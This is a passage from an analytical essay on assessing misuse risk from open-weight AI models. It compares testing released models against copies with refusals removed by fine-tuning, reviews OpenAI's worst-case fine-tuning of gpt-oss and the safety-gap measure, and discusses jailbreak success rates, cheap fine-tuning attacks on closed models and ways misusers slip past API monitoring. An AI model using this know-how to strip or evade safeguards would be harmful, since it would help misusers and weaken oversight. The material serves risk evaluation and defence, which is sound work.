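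Now suppose the developer improves the refusals until the released model helps with only 1% of requests, while the altered copy is as helpful as before. The average falls to 0.104, so the refusals prevent a lot of harm. But the assessor who tests only the released model reports 0.01, less than a tenth of the correct figure. As refusals improve, testing the released model reveals less about the remaining risk from deliberate misuse.

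The released version is therefore the right one to test for accidental harms, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, where users have no reason to look for an altered copy. It is also the right one to test for impulsive misuse by people who would give up after a refusal or two. For these people s is close to zero, so the test should measure how often the safeguards fail in ordinary conversation. Testers should grade the help the model gives and vary the reasons a user offers, because refusal rates alone would have hidden much of what the terrorism pilot found.

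The released version is the wrong one to assess when misusers prepare. Someone who spends weeks planning a fraud or an attack has time to find a copy with the safeguards removed. WYSU describes a cybercrime forum where a user who wanted help with scam calls was told which removal tool to use. The released version is also the wrong one to assess for harms that a very small number of people could make catastrophic, such as biological attacks. Even if 99% of misusers never used an altered copy, the remaining 1% could account for most of the expected harm.

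## The case for assessing the model with its safeguards removed

Publishing a model's weights also gives people every version they can cheaply make from them. The copy someone eventually uses for fraud or an attack may therefore behave quite differently from the copy the developer tested. If removing the safeguards costs almost nothing, counting the released model's refusals measures the wrong thing, because the count only reflects how the unaltered model responds, and the people who most worry an assessor have probably altered it.

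OpenAI accepted this argument for gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) says that testing should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

The argument depends on how much it costs to remove the safeguards. If removing them cost as much as training a new model, the developer would not, in practice, be handing over the altered version. Removing refusals costs far less than that. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), in which an American developer explains how it decides on open releases, calls refusals shallow and cites several independent ways around them.

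### The cheapest altered version and the strongest one

People who agree that an assessor should alter the model first can still disagree about how far to go.

The version with safeguards removed is the easiest modified version to make, and people who can't make one can download one. It therefore represents what is available to almost anyone who plans misuse in advance, from a lone fraudster to a novice interested in pathogens.

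Far fewer people could make the strongest fine-tuned version, because it takes machine-learning engineers, data from the dangerous field and a lot of computing power. The likely makers are state programmes and unusually well-funded groups. A company could also make one by accident. Wallace and colleagues note that a model can gain dangerous abilities as a by-product of training for general science or security work. If the company then published the model's weights, the novice could download those too.

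Testing only the version that is cheapest to make may miss abilities that a skilled team could add, while testing only the strongest version may overstate what novices could add. Wallace and colleagues made both versions of gpt-oss, so their study is good evidence of how much the two can differ.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The researchers worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, shortly before its release. They considered an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch but could extensively retrain an existing one.

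A further round of training was enough to bring gpt-oss's refusal rate close to 0%, and it left the model's scores on general benchmarks intact. To make the strongest versions, the researchers trained one copy for biology and another for cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far below a dangerous level and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

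OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, classes a model as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful counterfactual help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues used o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, as a reference point because OpenAI had judged it to be below that level. If the altered gpt-oss scored below o3, it was presumably below High as well. This offers limited reassurance, because METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the threshold and above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests.

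The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the results for the copy trained for biology.

| Test | What it asks for | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
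| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, though by small margins on most tests. It beat the expert baseline on the long written answers but not on the questions about laboratory protocols. According to Agarwal and colleagues, every model they tested, including o3, scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA and below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench.

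SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The model card, which also covers SecureBio's manual testing and longer design tasks, is slightly more favourable to release because it rates the altered model below o3 in reliability and depth. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, but OpenAI later tested both and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss.

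The extra training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The resulting model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues report that the resulting model remained three percentage points behind o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

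Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and better use of a web browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks and browsing found something useful only 4% of the time. Most cybersecurity failures involved general skills, such as managing time and using tools, and OpenAI had already trained the released model heavily on those.

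Which version was tested therefore mattered greatly on the biology test that asks openly about weapons, and hardly at all in cybersecurity. This is due as much to the tests as to the model, because most tests of dangerous abilities use harmless-looking stand-ins for harmful tasks, and a released model will usually answer those. An assessor can learn a lot about a model's abilities from such tests without removing its safeguards, as long as someone checks for refusals.

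However, the cybersecurity result may not carry over to current models. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Once models have the general skills that gpt-oss lacked, specialist training could add much more capability.

### A data filter that made little difference

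Besides training gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI had tried to limit its knowledge of biology. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. If this had worked well, removing the refusals would have revealed noticeable gaps in the model's knowledge of biology.

To test whether reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's training had affected its biology ability, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training had not included the same reduction. They removed the refusals from both models, found similar biology scores, and detected no substantial effect from reducing the data.

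They find this mildly reassuring, because if halving the data did little to lower the model's ability, an attacker may not gain much by putting it back. But they did not try retraining on the filtered-out documents, which they list among the methods that might have produced a stronger model. The comparison is also weak evidence about what a thorough filter would do, because the two models may differ in other ways and only part of the biology data was removed.

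### Rivals that nobody fine-tuned

OpenAI put much more effort into its own model than into the open models it compared it with. Wallace and colleagues used prompts to get past the rivals' refusals but did not fine-tune them, and in OpenAI's own biology tests the rivals had no web browser, while the altered gpt-oss did. This affects the estimate of marginal risk in a predictable way. Let e(new) be the number of points by which a test understates what an attacker could get out of the new model, and e(old) the same shortfall for the best existing model. Then:

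measured lead = true lead + e(old) − e(new)

OpenAI worked hard to make e(new) small but did little to reduce e(old), so the study tends to overstate what gpt-oss added. For example, gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1-0528 by three to five points on SecureBio's tests. If the same kind of fine-tuning would have raised DeepSeek's score by four points, gpt-oss had little or no real lead. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate the rivals' worst-case abilities. They lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model, but they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to gauge roughly how much browsing could help a rival.

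Overstating a model's lead over its rivals is a safer error for a developer than understating it, because if the measured lead is small, the true lead is probably even smaller. But if the measured lead had been large, OpenAI couldn't have known how much of it was real without fine-tuning the rival models too.

The study's fairer comparison is between the rivals and the released gpt-oss without a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. But nobody had trained these models for harm, so the comparison cannot show which would be the most dangerous after such training. Such training might work better on gpt-oss than on its rivals, or gpt-oss might be easier to fine-tune and run. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores do not capture ease of fine-tuning.

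They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological ability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. The version they presented at a conference in 2026 describes the net new harm as ["limited"]. They caution that the results are noisy and say developers should also weigh absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added only a little risk.

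### Measuring the gap between versions

The gpt-oss study required OpenAI's own training system and data that outsiders do not have. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, present a method that needs fewer resources. They score a model before and after removing its safeguards and call the difference the safety gap. The gap measures how much it matters whether a model is assessed with or without them.

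Ideally, they would ask each model realistic questions about weapons and have experts check the answers. No such benchmark exists as far as they know, and publishing one would itself be dangerous. So they measure two things separately. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, with questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, whether or not the answers are right. They multiply the two:

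effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

They applied this to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 model families, which range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The Llama models' accuracy in biology rose with size, from around 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

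To see how the measure works, suppose that the smallest and the largest Llama model both comply with 4% of harmful requests as released and 90% once altered. These rates are invented but within the reported ranges.

| | Accuracy | As released | Safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 0.55 | 0.55 × 0.04 = 0.022 | 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Largest model | 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.034 | 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 | 0.731 |

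The two released models look almost equally safe, with scores of 0.022 and 0.034. Once altered, the larger one scores 0.27 higher. In both families, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the scores of released models stayed roughly level as size increased, while those of altered models rose. An assessor who tested only released models would see no sign that the larger ones would be more useful to a misuser.

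The multiplication probably understates how quickly the gap grows. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing. Correcting for guessing lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.40 and the largest model's from 0.85 to 0.80. The gap then doubles from 0.344 to 0.688, whereas without the correction it grows by about half.

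The measure has other weaknesses, several of which are noted in the paper that introduced it. The score would be too high if a model knew less about dangerous questions than about the harmless ones that stand in for them. The study covered two model families, both now old, and neither had safeguards designed to resist removal. Removing the safeguards can also damage a model. Copies altered by fine-tuning gave worse answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, though a second method, without training, left the quality about the same. The multiple-choice scores did not reveal this damage.

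The safety gap measures how wrong an assessor could be about a model's abilities by testing it only as released. It doesn't measure marginal risk, because it compares two versions of the same model and ignores what people already have. In the earlier example, it corresponds to the difference between 102 and 112 units of harm, the totals if the new model were the only AI available. If equally capable altered models are already online, a model can have a wide safety gap and add nothing to the risk.

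### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Some of the same researchers had already proposed, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), that companies publish results from both before and after mitigation. They use "mitigation" for any measure that restrains a model, including refusal training and filters. Their pre-mitigation model never refuses a request, so it is close to the model with its safeguards removed. Such a model may never have existed during development, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. In that case, the company would have to make one for the test.

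They describe four possible outcomes and what each would mean for a release.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Offered through an API | Published as open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Likely safe | Likely safe |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe | May be safe |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
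| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

Reliable refusals can make a dangerous model acceptable to offer through an API, but never to release with open weights. If a developer already knows that it will publish the weights, the assessment depends almost entirely on the test without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues still want the other test results, partly because a safeguard that fails on a harmless model will also fail on a later, more dangerous one. Those results also matter for accidental harm.

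Bowen and colleagues use "dangerous" in an absolute sense, not relative to a baseline, so they would call an open release unsafe even if people could already download an equally dangerous model. Someone who cares only about marginal risk could accept their advice on which version to test but reject the last two verdicts in the right-hand column.

In March 2025 hardly any company reported test results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues praised OpenAI for doing so with o1. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models without saying how often that version refused, and Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place. Among developers of open models, Meta had published a single sentence on whether Llama 3.1 could help with weapons, without specifying which version it had tested, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation of V3.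 A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers asked for risk estimates both with and without safeguards.

Thinking Machines Lab came closer to this standard when it released Inkling, a large open-weight model, in July 2026. It ran its own tests, had four outside organisations test the model, and fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case abilities. For weapons and cyberattacks, the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which were meant to show what the model could do without its safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Two weeks later, it used the same method for a smaller model and reached the same conclusion in the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

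The company was right to test the altered versions, but it published scores only for the released model. For example, the released Inkling scored 78.0% on a safety test with adversarial prompts, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Scores for the variants without refusals matter more for deliberate misuse, and without them readers can't tell whether Inkling was well behind other open models in dangerous abilities or only just level with them.

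Thinking Machines Lab did consider whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, which test scores don't measure. Hardware requirements limit this to some extent. Even in compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes, which a single high-end data-centre chip can provide. Removing the safeguards cheaply therefore doesn't always make the altered model accessible to everyone, although people can rent the hardware.

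Bowen et al. and Bengio et al. also point to a harm that none of these tests would detect. Attackers can study an open model's weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. An assessor would have to test attacks on the closed models to estimate that risk, because no version of the open model would show it in its answers.

### How few people could do this

Critics of worst-case testing object that hardly anyone could do what OpenAI did to gpt-oss. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses an open-weight programming model, takes this position. It assumes that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models, and leaves out malicious fine-tuning for that reason. Meta compared the released model with three open rivals, including gpt-oss-120b. Code World Model solved 25% of 40 hacking challenges, while the rivals solved between 17.5% and 27.5%,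 and it did no better than them in biology and chemistry. Meta concluded that the release added no frontier risk.

Meta's assumption is a fair reason to leave out the strongest fine-tuned version, but not the safeguards-removed one, which a non-expert can download ready-made.

The omission may have made little difference. Few of the models refused Meta's biology and chemistry questions, and the gpt-oss study suggests that removing refusals from models of that generation did little to improve their hacking ability. But Meta noticed that models sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge without attempting it, and suspected that safety training was the cause. It singled out gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the hard challenges. If safety training lowered that model's score, Meta set its comparison baseline too low and made its own model, Code World Model, look riskier than it was.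 A similar reduction in Code World Model's score would have had the opposite effect. Testing every model with its safeguards removed would have shown whether safety training was affecting the results, and Meta says it intends to explore fine-tuning in future assessments.

The objection has more force for the strongest version. A group with a million dollars for computing could hire trained biologists instead, so the model's counterfactual uplift to that group may be small even if its test scores are high. Still, a few actors can account for a substantial share of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people misuse the safeguards-removed version and that the model's help gives each a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that five teams make the strongest version, and that it gives each a one-in-10,000 chance. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.001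 from the individuals and 0.0005 from the teams, so the teams account for a third of the risk even though they are about 0.5% of the misusers.

Nobody has good estimates of how many groups could or would make the strongest version of a model, which is a practical reason to test that version. If it adds little to what people already have, the assessor doesn't need those estimates, as was roughly the case with gpt-oss. If it turns out to be dangerous, the assessor has to estimate how many groups could and would make it, and what they could do without it.

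### Whether developers try hard enough

The opposite objection is that developers' attacks on their own models are too weak. A "worst-case" test finds only the worst that one team could produce in the time it had, while attackers can keep trying for years and use methods invented later. A developer who hopes to release a model also has little incentive to find an attack that would stop the release. Agarwal and colleagues say their cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds.

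Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have fallen short. Their specialist data was small and incomplete. The cybersecurity data, for instance, had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their models also used simple tools, although other researchers have had better results by dividing a task among several copies of a model. An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts is feasible for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

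METR's outside review of the method is useful, though its independence was limited. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its statement before publication and had it remove one reference to an unpublished draft. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. Some of these improved the attack, such as adding training data on errors in laboratory protocols, where gpt-oss was weakest. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent points.

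OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but it did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. Outsiders can see that the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but cannot tell how much higher it would have had to score for OpenAI to withhold it. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

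Still, OpenAI used the training methods it uses for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. In cybersecurity, the other techniques it tried added no more than four percentage points. The study probably gives a reasonable estimate of what a capable attacker could have done with gpt-oss in 2025, but a less reliable one of what attackers will be able to do with the same weights a few years later.

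Weak testing affects the two kinds of risk differently. If a developer falls short by the same amount with the new model and its rivals, e(new) and e(old) cancel out and the estimate of the new model's lead is still correct, but the estimate of its absolute ability is too low by the full amount. A moderately good attack is therefore enough for comparing a release with existing open models, provided the developer attacks all the models equally hard. To show that a model is below a fixed danger level, the developer needs an attack nearly as good as any that a real adversary will ever make.

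## The case for comparing with models already available

How much more capable a new model is than those already available matters because people who want to misuse it could use another model instead. If they can already get an equally capable model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, withholding the new one prevents little harm.

Williams and colleagues mention similar reasoning about research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a novel pathogen adds a new risk. They point out that this research is under strict regulatory oversight, while frontier AI is not.

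An existing model can substitute for a new one only if misusers know about it and can switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues call both conditions questionable, because a would-be attacker may know only the famous models, and some models are harder to run than others. Suppose 100 people would use a new model for fraud, and 80 of them would otherwise find an equally good altered copy of an older model. Withholding the new model would then stop the other 20, even though the two models would perform equally well in tests.

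The argument applies only to deliberate misuse. The number of accidents grows with the number of users. Williams and colleagues think substitution is even less plausible for the risk that a model escapes human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost double the risk from one.

### Removing the safeguards on both sides

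If misusers can get both models with their safeguards removed, an assessor should compare them in that condition. In the earlier example, harm was 102 units a year with the new model alone as released, 112 with its safeguards removed, and 109 with existing models altered in the same way. If those existing models led to only 103 units as released, comparing the models as released would make the new one look less harmful, although it leads to more harm once the safeguards are removed.

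| | New model as released | New model with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models as released | 103 − 103 = 0 | 112 − 103 = 9 |
| Existing models with safeguards removed | 109 − 109 = 0 | 112 − 109 = 3 |

Misusers who prepare will use altered copies of whichever model helps them most, so the correct figure is 3. An assessor who alters only the new model gets 9, which includes 6 units of harm that people can already do by altering the older models. Altering only the older models gives 0, because the new model's refusals hide its advantage. Altering neither also gives 0 here, but with other numbers the result could be too high or too low, depending heavily on which model refuses more.

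A like-for-like comparison should remove the safeguards from both sides and give them the same fine-tuning, tools and number of attempts. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so it probably overstated its own model's lead.

A like-for-like comparison sometimes requires treating the two models differently. To assess misuse, the assessor should test each model in the most harmful condition that the relevant misusers could achieve with little money or effort. For two ordinary open models, that means testing them with refusals removed. Nobody outside the company can edit a closed model's weights, so the assessor should test what people can get from it through jailbreaks or the provider's fine-tuning service. For accidental harm, the assessor should compare both models as released.

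### Existing open models

The substitution argument is most convincing when both models are open. The older one will stay available whatever the developer decides, altered copies are already in circulation, and someone who can run one open model can usually run another of the same size.

This comparison is also the easiest to check, because anyone can download an open-weight rival and test it. Closed rivals are much harder to assess because, as Williams and colleagues note, companies keep some safeguards confidential and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal all of them. Companies can struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

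Equal test scores are not enough to show that an open release adds no risk. If the older model needs a rack of data-centre chips and the new one runs on a single chip, the new one will reach people who could not use the older one. The assessor should therefore look for an existing model that is as capable in the dangerous field and as easy to run. A model with a similar average score across many fields could still be far less capable in the dangerous one.

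### Closed models and the open-weight paradox

The best closed models are more capable than the best open ones. If people could freely misuse the closed models, the baseline would be high and an open release would add little risk. How freely people can misuse them is disputed.

Jailbreaks still work fairly often. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* reported that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time, based on developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. It also reported that this rate had been falling. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5.

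A harmful project usually needs more than one answer. At that rate, someone who needed 20 answers that the model would normally refuse to give would make about 300 attempts, all on the provider's computers. Real attempts aren't independent, and a person who finds a working jailbreak can reuse it until the provider notices. The calculation still illustrates why a jailbroken closed model is a poorer tool for a long project than an altered open model of the same ability, which answers on the first attempt and in private.

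Fine-tuning services might be an easier way to get a model without safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that fine-tuning defeats the safeguards of closed models too, so restricting the publication of weights addresses only part of the problem. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, relies mainly on a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues. They undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, with ten training examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. They also undid the safety training of Llama 2, an open model.

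This is good evidence that a closed model's trained refusals deserve no more credit than an open model's, at least where the provider sells fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about today's closed models, because Qi and colleagues tested only one, which OpenAI has long since surpassed, and providers may now screen training data more strictly. Gomes notes that most commercial models come with some form of fine-tuning, but that does not show whether customers can fine-tune the most capable ones, or how much harmful training a provider would allow.

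The study also concerns safeguards inside the model. If fine-tuning removes a closed model's refusals, the provider can still test the model before the customer uses it, filter its answers and close the account, because the model runs on the provider's computers.

An assessor who wants to count closed models in the baseline should test the fine-tuning services on sale when the open-weight model is released. If a tester can get sustained dangerous help through one of these services without losing the account, the baseline should include that closed model at close to its full ability.

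Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. Gomes's narrower claim is that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards tools that nobody monitors. As evidence, Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that office workers get around their employers' rules when substitutes are easy to get, but not that an attacker could replace a withheld model that has no equal.

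### The same model offered only through an API

A company that has paid to train a model has little reason to delete it. If it doesn't publish the weights, it will usually sell access through an API. The practical question for the company is therefore how much more harm people would do with the weights than with the API.

Let A be the new model offered through an API, with v and B as before. Then:

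marginal risk of publishing = R(B together with v) − R(B together with A)

Leaving aside benefits to defenders, this figure can't be higher than the one from a comparison with existing open models alone, because misusers can also get some help from an API. In the example, suppose the API's safeguards work well and the hosted model alone would lead to fewer than 109 units of harm. Misusers then keep using their altered older models, and publishing the weights adds 112 − 109 = 3 units. If the safeguards are poor and the hosted model would lead to 111 units, publishing the weights adds only 112 − 111 = 1 unit.

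A developer could therefore make an open release look almost harmless by protecting its API poorly. To avoid rewarding this, the assessor should assume the API has the best safeguards the developer could reasonably run.

The hosted and open-weight versions of a model have the same abilities, so ability tests can't tell them apart. Refusals may make little difference either if users can jailbreak the hosted version. Most of the remaining difference comes from what the provider does. Anthropic (2026) describes a four-layer plan from October 2024. Access rules loosen the safeguards only for vetted partners. Classifiers, which are separate models that look for harmful content, check requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring examines the answers in more depth, and staff respond quickly to new jailbreaks by retraining the classifiers.

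Even weak monitoring can matter a lot over a long project. Suppose that a provider detects only one harmful request in 100 and closes the account the first time it does. The chance that a project of 300 requests finishes undetected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This overstates the protection, because wording that evades a monitor once will probably evade it again, and a misuser can open new accounts. But the provider cannot catch a person who runs the weights at home, however long the project takes.

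Being able to withdraw a model is most useful when its risks are uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is much more dangerous than its tests suggest and would cause 40 extra units of harm a year. If the provider discovers this after three months and shuts off access, the expected extra harm is 0.1 × 40 × 0.25 = 1 unit. If the weights are public and remain useful to people who misuse them for two years, it is 0.1 × 40 × 2 = 8 units. The 7-unit difference comes entirely from how long people can use the model, so tests of its refusals or abilities would not reveal it.

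An API also keeps the weights private only as long as nobody steals them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats release and unauthorised modification as similar dangers because either may let people remove the safeguards. A company with poor security should therefore include some chance of theft when it estimates the risk of the API version, which makes the added risk of publishing smaller.

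Not every developer can offer an API instead of releasing weights. A university group may be unable to pay for hosting, so it may have to choose between publishing the weights and publishing nothing. The comparison with an API also leaves out benefits, which are Gomes's main concern. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, according to a 2024 study that Gomes cites, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, depending on an API often means sending data abroad.

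### Bringing a capability forward

Sometimes no equivalent open model exists yet, but one is likely to appear within months. A release then brings the capability forward. If the other model would have led to the same harm once it arrived, the release adds harm only for the time in between:

added harm = (yearly harm with the release − yearly harm without it) × years until another open model catches up

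The lag of less than a year mentioned earlier was shortening as of November 2025, according to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report*. One year is therefore a reasonable upper limit on how long an open model that matches the best closed model would add extra harm. At 3 extra units of harm a year, such a release adds at most 3 units in total. With a six-month lag, it adds 1.5.

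Most open releases do not match the best closed models. If progress is steady, a new model that closes a quarter of the gap between the best open and best closed models is ahead of other open models by about a quarter of the lag. With a one-year lag, that is about three months, so at the same rate of 3 units a year the release adds about 0.75 units. Using the full lag for every open release would greatly exaggerate the effect.

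The estimate is for general ability, so an assessor concerned with biology or hacking should check whether open models trail by the same amount in those areas. The lag also depends on the past behaviour of the developers whose releases are being assessed. If one of the leading open developers stopped publishing, others would probably take longer than the historical lag to catch up.

The possibility that nobody else publishes an equivalent model matters even more. Suppose there is an 80% chance that another developer publishes one in six months and a 20% chance that nobody does for five years. The expected wait is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 years. At 3 units of harm per year, the release adds 4.2 units, compared with 1.5 if the wait were certain to be six months. A small chance of a long wait can therefore add more to the expected harm than the typical lag does. Developers are also more likely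 to hold back models they consider dangerous, which are the ones an assessor worries about most.

The yearly rate of harm may also not be constant. Software companies need time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, so harm could be greatest in the first months after a release. A delay would give them time to prepare, so it can prevent harm that the formula counts as only postponed. But defenders with access to the weights may find and fix those flaws sooner.

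### Rivals' models in company safety policies

Several AI companies account for substitution in their own rules. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred to rivals' models, either explicitly or by implication. The table gives the wording they found, except for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where it gives a newer version.

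| Company | Version | How rivals' models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | They can help justify going ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | They are a factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's less protected system can justify weaker safeguards, on conditions |
| Meta | February 2025, updated April 2026 | A model was "critical" only if the threat would not occur without it |
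| Microsoft | February 2025 | Added ability counts relative to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Added ability counts relative to public research and existing tools such as web search |

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In the May 2025 version, the company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and it promised to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that clause.

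Anthropic's policy now requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs only two executives' approval. Other commitments in the policy require more caution. For example, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can contain catastrophic risk, it must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its most capable models until it can.

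OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old one but has more conditions. According to OpenAI's summary in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Google DeepMind uses two baselines in one document. It defines dangerous levels of misuse capability relative to a world without generative AI. But when deciding whether to release a model that has reached such a level, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. A model can therefore count as dangerous under the first baseline and still be acceptable to release because of the models rivals have made public. The company may also accept weaker security for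 the weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

Meta's old wording made it hard to call a model critical, because a threat did not qualify if any other model could also enable it. The company introduced an updated framework in April 2026. Its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes testing before and after safeguards are applied, for open, API and closed releases. The policy now addresses which version of a model is tested, but the announcement does not specify a comparison baseline.

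In their clauses on rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare their safeguards with the rival's, but they don't specify whether they would assess an open rival with its refusals intact or after someone has removed them. Under the like-for-like rule, refusals that are easy to remove barely count as safeguards. A single capable open model would then meet much of the condition for weakening safeguards on closed models, though OpenAI would still have to show that its change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. That would be hard to show for misusers who know OpenAI's chatbot but have never heard of the open model.

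## The case for a fixed baseline or an absolute limit

A baseline of existing models rises whenever someone publishes a more dangerous one. If each new model need only be slightly more dangerous than those already available, a series of releases can raise total harm a lot without any assessor reporting a large increase. Critics of this practice want assessors to keep the baseline fixed, or to set a limit on total risk that no release may cross.

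In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by including only 2023 technology. That example isn't strictly free of AI, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but the date stays fixed. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen warn that a shift to post-AI baselines could make every model look safe when judged by the risk it adds, even as the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

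### Ten small increases

Suppose a type of harm totals 100 units a year without AI, and ten successive releases each raise it by 5%. After the tenth release, the total is 100 × 1.05¹⁰ = 162.9 units a year, an increase of 63%.

| Release | Yearly harm afterwards | Added to the previous total | Added to the pre-AI total |
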